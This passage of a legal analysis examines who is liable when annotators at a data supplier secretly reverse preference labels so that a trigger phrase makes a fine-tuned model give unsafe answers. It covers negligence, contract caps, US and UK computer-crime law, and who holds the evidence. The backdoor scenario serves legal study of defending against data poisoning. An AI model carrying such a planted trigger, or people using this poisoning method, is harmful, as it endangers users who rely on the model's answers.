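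They would matter even more in a negligence claim. The user would have to show that the developer owed a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and caused the injury through that failure. A deliberate crime by someone else can break the chain of causation if it was not reasonably foreseeable. Researchers have published poisoning attacks on preference data since 2023, so a large developer would struggle to argue that such an attack was unforeseeable. It could more plausibly argue that it did what careful companies in the industry do, though common practice is not a complete defence.

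British product liability law has not followed the EU's reform. The Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, is consulting on changes, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *The New EU Product Liability Reform*.

### What the developer can recover from the supplier

A developer that has compensated the user will also have paid to investigate, retrain the model and reassure its customers. In the United States, the economic loss rule generally prevents a buyer from using negligence or product liability law to recover purely financial losses from a product that failed to meet expectations, because the buyer and seller could have allocated this risk in their contract. The cost of retraining a model is a financial loss, so the developer would have to rely mainly on its contract with the seller to recover it.

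The rule has exceptions for fraud. In *Robinson Helicopter v. Dana* (2004), a supplier had falsely certified that its helicopter parts met the agreed specification, and California's Supreme Court allowed the buyer to sue for fraud. A supplier whose managers planted the reversals and certified the labels as honest would be in a similar position. If annotators deceived their managers as well as the buyer, a fraud claim against the supplier would be much weaker.

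Contracts between large developers and data suppliers are seldom public, so it is unclear how many mention sabotage. In commercial service contracts, suppliers commonly promise professional care and disclaim other warranties. These contracts often cap damages at the fees paid over a period such as a year and exclude indirect losses like lost profits. Indemnities, promises to cover the other side's losses, often apply to copyright claims and may not extend to injuries that a model causes.

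Such a cap could leave the developer with most of the loss. Suppose the developer paid $500,000 for the comparisons, the price of one of the smaller contracts in Lambert's account, and then pays the user $300,000 and spends $4 million on retraining. If the cap equals the fees, the developer can recover at most $500,000 of its $4.3 million loss, or about 12 per cent. Courts often refuse to enforce a cap that would protect a company from its own fraud, but this again helps the developer only if the company's managers were involved.

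Penningtons Manches Cooper's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* advises buyers of AI to ask for better terms, including audit rights, deadlines for reporting incidents, warranties of data integrity and a clear allocation of liability. For preference data, the integrity warranty should expressly cover dishonest judgements as well as altered files.

Even a generous indemnity is worth only as much as the supplier can pay. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) describes insurance exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. It models professional services in 24 combinations of job and country. In the model, a provider's available capital is the tighter limit on its promises in three combinations when insurance pays, and in 11 when it does not. Bauer runs a consultancy and does not claim to have estimated the model's parameters from data. The figures do not cover data labelling,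 but a small labelling firm without insurance would also be limited by its capital.

A supplier that has paid the developer can sue the annotators for breach of contract or fraud, but the annotators are unlikely to have millions of dollars. The supplier is also not always liable for what they do. American and English courts generally hold employers responsible for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, but usually not for those of independent contractors. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court held that the supermarket chain Morrisons was not liable for an employee who had leaked payroll data to pursue a grudge. A supplier could make a similar argument about employees who sabotaged labels for their own purposes.

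### Prosecuting an annotator who had permission

The main American computer crime law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it an offence to obtain information from a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that a Georgia police sergeant had not exceeded his access when he took money to look up a licence plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The offence covers people who enter files or databases that are off limits to them, but not people who use permitted access for a bad purpose.

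The annotators who reversed the 500 labels resemble the sergeant because they opened only the comparisons on their own task lists and entered verdicts where the platform allowed them to. An annotator who got into a colleague's account to change finished labels would be in a different position.

A separate damage offence in the same Act fits the annotators' conduct better. It applies to anyone who knowingly transmits information or commands and thereby intentionally causes unauthorised damage to a computer, which includes impairing the integrity of data. The damage must be unauthorised, but the access need not be. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court upheld the conviction of an IT administrator who had used his full access to delete his employer's files, because he had no permission to cause that damage.

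A defence lawyer could argue that the case is different because the administrator destroyed existing files, while the annotators only created new, false records. Prosecutors would answer that the false labels impaired the dataset as a whole, and later the model. The outcome is uncertain. If the conduct qualifies and causes at least $5,000 of loss in a year, the maximum sentence for a first offence is ten years.

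British law seems better suited to false labels. Section 3 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to knowingly do an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, either intending to impair the reliability of data or being reckless about doing so. In the *Zezev* case (2002), the High Court accepted that making a computer record a false sender for a message could affect the reliability of its data. Entering a false verdict in a preference record is similar.

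The annotators would say that they had permission to enter labels. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager sent about five million emails to his former employer, and the High Court held that the company's implied consent to receive email did not cover messages sent to disrupt its system. By the same reasoning, a supplier consents to honest judgements, including mistaken ones, but not to sabotage. The maximum sentence is ten years, and a more serious offence applies if the act creates a significant risk of serious harm to human welfare.

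Computer crime law is less useful against the supplier's managers, who can authorise changes on their own company's computers. Prosecutors could still argue that the delivered file damaged the developer's model. Ordinary fraud may be simpler to prove in both countries, because the managers took money for honest judgements knowing that some were false. Fraud may also be simpler to prove against annotators, whatever permissions their accounts had.

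### Who holds the proof

| Claim | What the claimant must show | Who has the best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| User against developer | the phrase makes the model unsafe, and its answer led to the injury | the user has the conversation and medical records; the developer has the model and training data |
| User against supplier, as maker of a component | the batch was defective and made the model defective | the developer has the delivered file; the supplier has the labelling logs |
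| Fine-tuning company against original developer | the original model already responded to the phrase, or its poison contributed | the original developer, or anyone who kept an unmodified copy |
| Developer against supplier | the supplier broke a specific promise, or its managers knew of the sabotage | the developer has the contract and the file; the supplier has its reviews and internal messages |
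| Supplier or prosecutor against annotator | a particular person reversed the labels on purpose | the supplier has activity and identity records; the annotators have their own messages |

The user's first problem is that the model may change before the trial. If the developer has retrained or withdrawn it, repeating the conversation proves little unless someone has kept the old version. Hacker and Holweg propose a voluntary repository of unmodified models, mainly to help courts distinguish the original developer's faults from those of companies that fine-tune the model. The repository would be equally useful for testing a suspected phrase.

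In the EU, a user who has made a plausible claim can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The law firm Freshfields warns that this evidence could include training data. The court must protect trade secrets, but it can do so by limiting who sees the documents. If the batch is disclosed, the user's expert could search it for the phrase.

That order applies only to the defendant. The directive leaves disclosure by third parties to national law, so a user who sues only the developer might obtain the comparisons but not the supplier's records of who judged them. If a dataset is a component, the user can also sue the supplier and ask it for those records.

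The developer needs the supplier's records even more, because its contract claim may depend on whether managers knew. It would be much better off if it had received provenance records with each delivery, before the supplier had any reason to discard them. A prosecutor would need those records to show a pattern, since a single reversed label looks like a mistake. An annotator who was wrong on all 100 comparisons containing the phrase, but about as accurate as everyone else on the rest, would struggle to explain that as carelessness.
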